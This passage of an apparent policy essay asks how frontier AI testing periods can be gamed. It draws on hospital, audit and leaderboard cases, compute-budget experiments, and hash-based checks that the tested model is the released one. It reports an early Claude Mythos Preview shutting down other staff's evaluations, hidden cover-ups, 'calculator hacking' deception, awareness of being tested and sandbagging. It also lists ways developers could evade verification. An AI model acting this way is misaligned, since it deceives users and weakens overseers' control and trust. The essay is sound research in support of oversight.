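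The clearest lesson for AI is probably about release dates, because an evaluator whose results must go into a system card on launch day is in much the same position as a reviewer facing a deadline. Even with a long access period, the evaluator may have to do the most important work at the end, as METR did when OpenAI warned it of a possible bug two days before METR sent its draft report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Adding days at the start would not relieve that pressure, so the time between the final version's arrival and the deadline for results would matter more.

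The drug data also suggest a way to test whether a standard affects reported testing times. If the EU code's example rose from 20 business days to 30, and many reported periods then moved from just over 20 to just over 30, the standard would almost certainly be the cause. That shift would show that developers were planning around the number, but not whether they were padding their times or honestly complying.

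### South Korea's standard audit hours

South Korea's experience is closer to AI testing because its rule was meant to increase the time spent. In February 2019 the country's institute of certified public accountants set "standard audit hours", the time auditors should spend checking a company's accounts. The institute wanted better audits and more protection for investors.

Recorded hours then rose by 34% in a large sample of companies, from an average of 1,526.9 per audit in 2014 to 2018 to 2,049.8 in 2019 to 2021, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement*. The average fee rose by 65%, from about 116 million won to 191 million, because auditors recorded more hours and charged more for each one.

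It is harder to say whether the audits improved. Researchers often judge this by discretionary accruals, the part of a company's reported profit that depends on managers' accounting choices and that its ordinary business does not explain. Large accruals in either direction may mean that managers are manipulating the results, so values closer to zero suggest a better audit. Kim and Jeong (2022), in *The effect of application of standard audit hour on audit quality*, found that these accruals shrank after the standard took effect. They shrank more where audit hours had risen faster, which makes it less likely that the extra hours were recorded but not worked.

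The Korean Accounting Association reviewed the reforms and judged that the research so far could not fully support the accounting industry's case. A headline in The Asia Business Daily's *[Dimmed Accounting Reform] ①* said fees had risen 84.1% over four years, while the gain in quality was "minimal". South Korea had also introduced other reforms, including periodic designation of companies' auditors and new controls on internal accounting, so any gain may not be due to the standard hours alone.

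The association also looked at audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make to a company's draft accounts. It seems to have treated more adjustments as a sign that the longer audits were working, and fewer adjustments as a sign that internal controls were working. Both readings are reasonable, but together they let almost any result count as a success. AI testing has the same problem, because if evaluators find fewer flaws in a new model, the model may be safer or the testing may be worse.

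Audit firms log their own hours and earn more when they log more, so they have a motive to pad them. Their clients pay for those hours, so they have an equally strong motive to object. AI evaluators and developers don't have these opposing motives. METR takes no payment, so it gains nothing from a long access period, and a developer that gets good publicity from a long period has no reason to complain that some of the days went unused.

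Even so, South Korea provides the best evidence that requiring a minimum amount of testing could be worthwhile. Its standard counted hours of work, which cost money, and quality seems to have risen at least slightly. A minimum number of calendar days would be much cheaper to meet and would probably achieve less.

### The Llama 4 that topped the chart

AI developers have already had one well-known dispute about which version of a model a published figure describes. On Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, people type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which ran the site in 2025, turned the votes into a score for each model. A lead of 100 points predicts that voters will prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. Developers soon began quoting these scores in launch announcements.

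Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave a score of 1417 for a model called Maverick, enough for second place on the LMArena leaderboard. But the score belonged to what the announcement called an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version anyone could download. A few days later, LMArena ranked the downloadable version about 32nd.

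LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to voters. It changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the votes, in which the experimental Maverick often gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions. It also denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

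Meta had briefly disclosed the difference, and the score was genuine, but most readers attributed it to the wrong version. An access period that begins with an early checkpoint can mislead readers in the same way, because they will tend to assume that evaluators spent the whole time on the released model.

The case came to light quickly because Meta had published the weights, so outsiders could run the downloadable model and notice that it answered differently from the one on the leaderboard. Outsiders can't use this kind of check to find out how long an evaluator had the final version of a model.

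### Picking the best of many

Later that month, Singh and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a broader criticism of Chatbot Arena. They found that a few large developers could test many variants privately and publish only the best score. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% combined. In one of their experiments, training on Chatbot Arena data raised a model's results on similar questions by up to 112%.

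Private testing could inflate a developer's score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose that chance gives each measured score a standard deviation of about 10 points. A developer that enters one variant gets the true score on average, while a developer that enters 27 and reports the highest can expect a score about 20 points too high. Those 20 points correspond to winning only about 53% of votes against an equal model, but they could easily change the order of models that are close together at the top.

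LMArena said the paper contained errors and misleading claims. It pointed out that its private testing had been publicly described since March 2024 and that any developer could submit more models. It saw nothing unfair in one company choosing to enter more variants than another. A researcher at Google DeepMind also disputed the paper's count for Google's Gemma models. Singh and his colleagues had identified many of the private variants by asking the models who made them, which is not fully reliable. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose own models competed on the site.

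Trying several variants and releasing the one people like best is ordinary product development, and new votes after the release will gradually correct a lucky score. The practice becomes misleading when the published score still reflects that luck, or when the developer releases a different variant from the one that won. The second problem occurred with Llama 4, and LMArena's defence of private testing does not excuse it.

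Testing times are open to the same kind of selection. Because the Future of Life Institute compares only each company's longest access period, a company with more evaluators will tend to report a higher figure. If access periods average 14 days and vary by chance with a standard deviation of five days, a company with one evaluator would report 14 days on average, while a company with five would report about 20, even though its evaluators got no more time on average. This can happen without anyone intending it, and asking for every evaluator's dates would remove the advantage.

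### Graded on transparency and safety

Public indexes that grade whole companies show how developers respond when outsiders watch many things at once. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers on 100 questions about what they disclose, such as where their training data came from and how they tested for risks. In the first edition, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) gave ten companies an average score of 37 out of 100. Seven months later, in May 2024, the average for 14 companies was 58.

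Much of that improvement came from companies giving the researchers information that had not been public before. Each developer did this on about 17 of the 100 questions, on average. The new disclosures are useful to readers, and the index probably prompted them. But a company can raise its score by writing down what it already does, so the higher average did not show that any company had become more careful.

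The average score then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and Meta's score roughly halved. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers had rewritten many of the questions and added companies, some of which scored very badly. Still, the size of the fall and the much lower scores of particular companies suggest that some developers disclosed less as competition increased. Companies faced no penalty for a low score apart from embarrassment.

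IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, scored 14. The largest American developers mostly scored in the middle. The researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little incentive to lead. Bevan and Hood found that English ambulance services similarly aimed to reach the 75% target but not to exceed it. If developers treat testing times this way, most will settle on a time just long enough to avoid criticism rather than compete to have the longest.

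The Future of Life Institute's safety grades rose slightly over their first year. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic went from a C to a C+, OpenAI from a D+ to a C+, Google DeepMind from a D+ to a C, and Meta from an F to a D. The institute changed its questions and some of its experts between editions, so part of the rise may be due to changes in grading. A company that answers the institute's questionnaire for the first time can also gain credit without changing its practices.

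One episode suggests that journalists can achieve more than a grade can. OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy after news reports about the restrictive agreements it made departing staff sign. The institute then praised OpenAI in its July 2025 edition as the only company to have published its full policy. Public criticism of a specific document seems to have prompted the company to publish the policy.

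Together, these cases suggest that developers respond to public scores, that they change their disclosures faster than their practices, and that they can withdraw those disclosures when attention moves elsewhere. Attention to testing times could therefore lead developers to publish more dates for a while, which would be useful, without doing much more testing. None of the cases shows a developer falsifying an answer to an index.

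### How closely these cases resemble testing times

The people in each case had different opportunities to manipulate the figure and different reasons to do so.

| Case | Who controls the figure | Who can check it | What a poor figure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency waits in England | Hospital staff, who record arrivals and departures | Patients and inspectors, with no systematic audit in the early 2000s | Bad publicity, managers' jobs and, later, fines |
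| US drug reviews | The regulator, which chooses when to approve | Drug companies, which know when they applied | Possible loss of fees that pay for staff |
| South Korean audit hours | Audit firms, which log their own hours | Clients, who pay for the hours | Lower fees for the auditor |
| Chatbot Arena | Developers choose the variants and the public votes | LMArena, and anyone who can run the released model | Less publicity at launch |
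| Transparency and safety indexes | Companies, which choose what to disclose | Researchers, who mostly rely on documents and companies' answers | Embarrassment |
| AI testing periods | Developers, which set first access and usually the release date | Evaluators, who often need permission to publish | Criticism, and perhaps questions from the EU's AI Office |

The hospital evidence is the strongest, but English hospital managers were under more pressure than AI developers are. Managers could lose their jobs over waiting times, and this pressure produced both the gaming and the shorter waits. Developers face only mild penalties for short testing, so they have less reason to inflate their testing times and less reason to improve the testing itself. Both motives would grow if governments or large customers attached serious consequences to the number of days.

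Testing periods look harder to check independently than most of the other figures. English patients could tell a survey how long they had waited, and Korean clients could query a bill. AI evaluators know their own testing dates at least as precisely, but often can't publish them without permission. If penalties were introduced without better checks, AI developers would be most like the English hospitals of the early 2000s, which had strong reasons to improve figures that hardly anyone audited.

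South Korea and Chatbot Arena are closer comparisons. The Korean standard, like a minimum testing period, rewarded more time, and it seems to have produced a modest improvement at a high cost. Chatbot Arena involved some of the same companies that now report testing times. At least one of them, Meta, publicised a flattering score from a version that the public could not download, even though anyone could discover the difference within days. This makes it more plausible that a developer would quote a long access period made up mostly of early checkpoints, which outsiders are much less likely to discover. It is weaker evidence that a developer would deliberately create such a period, because Meta was competing for attention at a launch, and a few extra weeks of testing attract far less attention than second place on a popular leaderboard.

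## Experiments: what more testing finds

Padding a testing period matters only if real testing on those days would have found something. The most direct experiment would give matched teams of evaluators the same model for different numbers of days and compare their findings, but nobody appears to have published one. Researchers have instead varied how much computing a model can use during a test, and they have found that tests with low limits miss much of what some models can do. There is much less evidence on how giving evaluators more time affects what they find.

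### How results grow with the computing budget

Evaluators usually limit a model's work on each task by capping its tokens, the fragments of words that it reads and writes. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular raised the caps on some of their private hacking tests. When the cap on AISI's tasks rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt, models solved about another 8% of those tasks. Older models gained less from the extra tokens than newer ones.

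Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore raised the rate about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but used 25 times as many extra tokens. These returns diminish sooner than in the toy detection model but continue for longer. With the limit at 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, although a full evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

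*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment beyond hacking. It tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on the same five benchmarks with the same testing software. A model that filled its context window could summarise its earlier work and continue, and it could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts, the model got feedback on whether each answer was right.

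| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) | Still improving at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | About 12 | Mostly the newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | About 6 | Some models |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | About 9 | All six |
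| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | About 1 | Some models |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | About 0.1 | None |

The gains per tenfold increase are rough calculations from the other columns. They show that the gain on TerminalBench looks so small because the researchers raised that budget by only about a third. Every model was still improving when the TerminalBench budget ran out, whereas on HealthBench every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

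Extra attempts helped on all five benchmarks. Letting a model revise its answer added about 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it wasn't. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, which is generous because an ordinary user might not know which answer to trust. A hacker would have less trouble, because they can see whether a break-in worked.

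A larger token budget can also change the estimate of what a model can do. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens have an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they reach the same success rate on tasks that take roughly 14 hours. The 14-hour figure may be partly extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's set was 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Even so, a difference this large could easily change a decision about safeguards.

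Usage limits can cause the same problem as a low cap, because an evaluator forced to run a smaller test may underestimate the capabilities of the model the developer is about to release.

### When to stop

Evaluators would like to stop testing once extra spending no longer improves the results. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) points out that a score taken at this plateau has no clear meaning if results never level off. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. The philosopher Toby Ord cites METR's own chart for GPT-5, in which AI agents' gains stall as spending rises, while people keep completing longer tasks as they are paid more.

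joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR researchers, reports that scores from single attempts at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, typically level off too. But scores kept rising as the number of attempts grew, though METR's staff had expected those gains to level off as well. Combining attempts works well on RE-Bench because an agent can see its score and keep the best result. It would work less well for a task such as planning a biology experiment, where nobody can score the answer quickly.

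Evaluators also have to get a model to use the time it is given. joelbkr describes PostTrainBench, a test that gives agents ten hours to improve another model. Some agents stopped after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tended to do better. An evaluator who didn't notice would record ten hours of testing for runs that lasted less than half as long.

AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether more computing still lets a model solve harder tasks. This seems a better way to decide when to stop testing than a fixed number of days, at least for capabilities that a benchmark can measure.

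### What evaluators find with more time

Computing budgets do not measure how long people need to work out what to test. The best-known evidence on that is one unnamed person's account, in Windows Central, that GPT-4's testers found dangerous capabilities only after two months. GPT-4 is an old model, and its testers had few ready-made tests, so the same discovery might take a few days now. The account also leaves out how many hours they worked and whether OpenAI gave them a better version during that time.

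Charnock and colleagues give practical reasons to expect more from a longer evaluation. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in their software and repeat tests with doubtful results, which should reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. But developers have to assign staff to oversee the longer evaluation, and may have to delay a release. These arguments are plausible, but they don't show whether evaluators would find half as much in the third week as in the first, or almost nothing.

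Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 is more informative. Before letting its staff use an early version for coding work, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might act against it. A team ran about a dozen sets of tests at once, found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic says in the model's system card that the 24 hours of testing missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later, as staff used the model and the company monitored it. In one incident, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it shut down similar ones that other people were running.

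Internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model, and the company recorded a few dozen significant incidents. This use revealed problems that a day of testing had missed, but only partly because it lasted for weeks. Anthropic says that its automated tests did not imitate very long working sessions well, and that a small test group could not supply the variety of ordinary use. It also says the 24-hour limit encouraged the team to focus on the most blatant failures. A week of the same tests would probably have found somewhat more, but might still have missed the worst incidents.

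One of Anthropic's recommendations was to rehearse the tests on an even earlier version, so that staff could fix problems before the timed testing began. METR used its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in much this way.

Attempts to get past a model's safeguards are just as hard to schedule, because some weaknesses turn up within hours, as one did in GPT-5.5, while others may take far longer.

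### From an early checkpoint to the final version

AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on the same two simulated attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the earlier checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed the other simulation, Cooling Tower. A few weeks later, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

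With so few attempts, luck could explain part of this. If the two checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still be at least three successes ahead about 13% of the time. A broader comparison makes luck a less likely explanation. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 hacking benchmarks and puts the newer checkpoint about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, which was only two or three months ahead of the trend. So the two checkpoints may have been roughly four months of ordinary progress apart.

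According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners received the newer version on 7 April. If that is right, AISI's first published results were for a noticeably weaker model than the one the partners had. Some people who argued publicly that Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 were also relying on tests of the early checkpoint.

Harmful behaviour seems to have changed in the opposite direction. Anthropic says that nearly all of the incidents involved earlier versions and that it adjusted its training in response. It found no clear case of the final version covering up a forbidden action. But when monitoring its coding tool, it had found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts, so finding none in the final version means little unless staff had already used that version a great deal.

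An early checkpoint can make a model look less capable than it will be and, in some respects, worse behaved. Refusals can change especially fast, as SecureBio found with GPT-6.2 Astra. Days spent testing early checkpoints are therefore a poor substitute for days spent testing the final version for learning how the released model will behave, and testers may also be falsely reassured about its abilities.

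Mythos Preview is one model, and Anthropic described it as an unusually large advance, so most checkpoints may differ less. A better experiment would test many checkpoints from the same training run. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) does this with OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers published its intermediate checkpoints. It compares 16 of them on the same 76 tasks with the same scoring, so that only the checkpoint changes. The tasks test for behaviour such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Outsiders cannot do this with most frontier models because companies rarely share that many checkpoints.

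### What fits into a calendar day

Automation lets evaluators do much more testing in a day. For its full assessment of Mythos Preview's behaviour, Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts, more than any team could produce by hand. People were still a bottleneck, because the work also took many hundreds of hours of expert time.

Running many copies of a model at once also helps with some tests more than others. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget worked best for questions that a model can answer in one sitting. It worked worst for tasks in which the model changes files or systems, because each new attempt has to start from the beginning. For such tasks, using more computers cannot fully make up for having fewer days to test.

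The longest tests now limit how short a testing period can be, because a single attempt can take days. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR, a model has to recreate an entire program without seeing its source code. Clark (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 completed one task in 14 hours for $251, and that a person would need an estimated two to 17 weeks. The Decoder reports that a single attempt at one of the largest tasks ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

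An evaluator with seven days of access, as METR had with GPT-4.5, could not finish a run like that. An evaluator with 28 days could finish it once and have nine days left to study the result, which is too few to fix a fault and start again. MirrorCode measures programming skill rather than danger, but a realistic test of whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack or research project would have the same problem. AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a person a week.

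A week can therefore be more than enough for one kind of test and far too short for another. This weakens any comparison of testing times between years or companies, even when nobody has padded them. A developer that shortened testing from four weeks to one might have lost nothing on a set of medical questions but made the longest software tests impossible.

### Predicting misbehaviour before release

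OpenAI has tried to estimate directly how a model will behave once people use it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or deceiving the user about a tool. They used the share of bad replies as the forecast, and after the release they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

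The main trial used GPT-5.4. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After seeing the results, the researchers corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing their forecasts with, and both corrections made their method look less impressive.

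Forecasts for GPT-5.4 and two earlier models generally fell within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For types of banned content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that caused trouble before, got seven right. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues mostly blame a mismatch between the simulation and the real service. They suspect the main cause was generating the simulated replies through different software, a difference they have since fixed.

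The statistical evidence for the method is weaker than these examples suggest. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that it would misbehave as often as the previous model. They beat the usual tests in the final analysis, with a p-value of 0.047, meaning that chance alone would produce such a lead about 5% of the time. The p-value was 0.13 for the forecasts the team filed before the release. The method looks most useful when behaviour changes a lot between models, which is also when a forecast matters most.

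Its other advantage is realism. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real ones. The share for simulated conversations was much closer to that for real ones. Realistic tests might therefore reveal in a day a problem that another week of recognisable tests would miss.

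Outside evaluators could use a version of this method without seeing a company's private data. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with about 1.8 for those based on recent ChatGPT data. The evaluators would still need access to the model the company planned to release, or a very similar one.

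### Rare and unforeseen failures

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%, and testers would need about 30 million conversations to raise that to 95%. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce the failure about ten times daily. For failures this rare, the number and choice of conversations matter far more than how long testing lasts.

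New kinds of failure are even harder to find. For GPT-5.4, the team designed its search to detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least one in 35,000 replies, but the design assumed that the automated audit would notice anything that appeared ten times. The only evidence that the audit can find something new comes from calculator hacking, which it detected in a simulation of an earlier model that OpenAI had already released. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, so detecting it is only weak evidence that the audit would catch something rarer.

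Old conversations also cannot include tasks that people will give only to a more capable model. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview included replaying a week of real coding requests, but still missed the worst behaviours. Anthropic attributes the risk from those versions mainly to their greater abilities and the new uses they made possible, rather than to worse intentions.

The experiments with computing budgets have a similar limitation. They measure how well a model does on existing tasks when given a larger budget, so even a perfectly flat curve would not reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for or an ability that the model was deliberately hiding. In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested.

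Williams and colleagues suggest testing more of the conversations that seem likely to cause problems, then correcting the estimated rates for the oversampling. This could greatly reduce the testing needed to find rare failures, but it would not help with a failure that depends on an ability no earlier model had.

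## Measures of the model tested and the work done

Readers who know only the access period can't tell which model the evaluators examined or how much work they did on it. Developers and evaluators could also publish five other measures: the time evaluators had with the final version, backed by a hash of its weights; the hours they worked; the computing power they used; the share of a test plan they completed on the final version; and their level of access. A developer could game any of these too, but some would be much harder to game than others.

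### Matching the tested model to the released one

Final-version time is easy to calculate once someone has shown that the evaluator had the same weights the developer later released. A weight hash can show this in four steps.

1. When the evaluator receives a version, the developer runs its weight files through a public formula such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters.
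2. The developer sends the string to the evaluator or an auditor, who records the date. Nobody can work back from the string to the weights.
3. The evaluator's report lists the hash of each version and the days spent testing it.
4. At release, the developer hashes the weights on the computers that serve the public. If the result matches a filed hash, final-version time runs from the date of that filing.

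In the invented release from earlier sections, the final version arrived on day 26 and was released on day 28. The hash at release would match only the one filed on day 26, so final-version time would be two days. The waiting period annawang proposed would start with the same kind of filing.

Hashing even a very large model takes minutes or hours, so the time required is a poor excuse for refusing. But the developer computes both hashes, so it could file the hash of one model and give the evaluator a different model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how countries could check each other's AI projects, suggests using a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. It would hash the weights and code it was running and sign the result with a key stored in the chip. An inspector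 would then compare the signed hashes from testing and deployment. Hashes can also be compared without this hardware, but the comparison is then easier to fake.

Filing a false hash would be fraud, so most developers that wanted a better number would look for a safer method. The simplest lawful one is to hold back the finished model. This costs sales, but the loss is smaller if the company's own staff use the model in the meantime. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from the public for at least four months, and warns against delaying public release without also delaying development and internal use. A developer that delayed only the public release could report months of final-version time while its staff were already using the model for valuable work.

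### What the hash leaves out

A hash shows whether two files are identical, but not how much they differ. If a developer changes one of a model's billions of weights very slightly, about half of the bits in the hash change, so the new hash looks unrelated to the old one. Storing the same weights in a more compact number format also changes the hash, even if the model behaves almost exactly as before.

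Because this measure is so strict, it can make a developer look worse for fixing a fault. If the developer in the example corrects a small fault on day 27, final-version time falls from two days to one, although the evaluator has tested nearly the same model. A developer that cared about the figure would have a reason to leave the fault uncorrected.

A model can also behave very differently while its hash stays the same, which is probably a more serious problem. The product the public uses also includes a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), tools such as a web browser, and filters that block certain questions and answers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call changes to these parts "configuration drift" when they make an audit out of date. They warn that connecting a new tool or relaxing a filter can greatly change how easily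 people could misuse a model.

In SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, variants built on the same checkpoint differed completely in how often they refused dangerous requests. A hash of the checkpoint would presumably have been the same for all of them.

Developers could also exploit the gap with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, often stored in a separate file, that changes how the main model behaves. A developer could file the hash of the main weights early, train an adapter for several more weeks, and the hash would still match at release. Adapters are cheap to train, so this may be the least expensive way to inflate final-version time.

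The remedy is to file a list of every component with its hash. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a system that does this for privacy and security reasons. It first checks that the set of files matches an approved list, so nobody can add an extra one. It then checks the hash of each file, including the settings and tokenizer files (the tokenizer splits text into the pieces the model processes). It also runs the model from the same copy in memory that it checked, because reopening a file after the check would give someone a chance to swap it.

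*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the main weights and the adapter together, so a change to either breaks the match. It needs a separate signed record to tie the system prompt and the user's input to the model's output. Developers could file their prompts, tools and filters in a similar way, but they may change these so often that a complete match would last only days. Publishing two figures, one for the final weights and one for the launch configuration, would be more useful. For GPT-6.2 Astra, these would have been up to 22 days and 11 days.

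### When a changed model is similar enough

Since an exact match is so strict, a standard would probably have to accept a "substantially similar" model. The dispute over OpenAI's checkpoints in April 2025 was partly about what counts as similar.

Format changes are the easiest to handle. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way for customers to check a company's AI computations by repeating some of them. The method uses hashes to show that nobody has altered the records, but allows small differences in the repeated results because different hardware rounds numbers differently. An auditor could similarly give the same inputs to the tested model and a converted copy, and accept the copy if the results were nearly equal.

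Further training is harder to judge. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that developers often change a model after outside evaluators have had access to it. If banning such changes is unrealistic, the paper suggests limiting them and keeping a tamper-resistant record of each one, to show that the released model is the tested one with only a few small alterations. But developers could easily exploit a limit on the amount of training, because a little training can greatly change how a model performs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance in models that were hiding their abilities.

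The rule should therefore also compare behaviour, by giving both versions the same sample of tests. Small samples can miss real differences. Suppose each version complies with two out of 100 dangerous requests. The released version's true rate could still plausibly be about 3 percentage points higher. If each complied with 20 out of 1,000, evaluators could rule out a rise of much more than 1 point. A rule that accepted any model for which evaluators "found no significant difference" would reward developers for small samples. The rule should instead set the largest acceptable difference and require enough tests to rule out anything bigger.

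Evaluators should choose the sample after the developer has frozen the version, so that the developer can't train the model on it. They should also set the limit separately for each risk, because a late round of training that taught the model to refuse more requests might invalidate earlier safeguard tests but not tests of its biological knowledge.

### What outsiders can confirm

People outside the developer and its evaluators can currently check almost none of this. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, writes in *safety cases we can check together 2* (2026) that even when an inspector's tools are public, people cannot check whether the system tested is the one they use or whether the published test record is complete. Tang adds that a model called 4.5 today may differ from the one called 4.5 tomorrow.

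Tang's solution is modeled on proprietary operating systems, whose makers can keep the code private while identifying each component by its hash. Each released version of a model would carry a hash in its name. The developer would run the tests for its system card inside a trusted execution environment that recorded every exchange. It would then place an identical copy of the model in escrow and commit to a schedule for revealing it so that anyone could check the old claims, for example once public models had overtaken it on every tracked risk.

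Escrow is the most useful part of the proposal for detecting gaming, because outsiders might later discover a false hash, and the developer filing it would know that. But the delay could be long, and a company that had lost interest in an old model might find reasons to postpone the reveal.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model on secure hardware, in which the evaluators could not see Google's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that an earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, used only public stand-ins for the confidential material.

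The 2026 pilot was built to protect secrets and has clear limits as a way to prove which model someone tested. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and checked the proof of what was running. The model also fitted on one chip, whereas the largest models need many. Computing overhead was below 5%, so the main expense was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. The method looks affordable for a large company but not yet ready for its most important models.

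Without such hardware, outsiders can only question the released model and compare its answers with those of the tested one. Researchers have studied this mainly to catch companies that charge for one model and secretly supply a cheaper one. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires a faithful copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for most frontier models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest company could recognise test questions and send only those to the right model, or mix answers from both models.

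Honest companies also make the comparison harder, because they adjust their system prompts and the randomness of the model's answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for a few very odd answers as a sign that another model is occasionally being substituted, since ordinary adjustments tend to shift all the answers a little. Evaluators are best placed to use these methods because they can save a model's answers before release and repeat the questions afterwards.

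### Evaluator-hours and computing

Even a perfect hash shows only that evaluators had the right model, not how much they tested it. In discussing testing times, Charnock and colleagues assume that staffing stays the same, so longer access means more hours of expert work. But evaluators may be idle for part of that time, and the simplest solution is to publish the hours they worked.

Evaluator-hours are the hours an evaluator's staff worked on a particular model. An evaluator can add them up from its time sheets, ideally with separate totals for each version of the model and for designing tests, running them and analysing the results. The developer does not hold these records and can see only when the evaluator used the model. METR's inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face suggests what a published figure might look like. MINT Research reports that the investigators spent six days on OpenAI's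 premises and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. With three investigators, that would be up to 18 person-days. But the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, and a reader could not have learned this from a count of hours.

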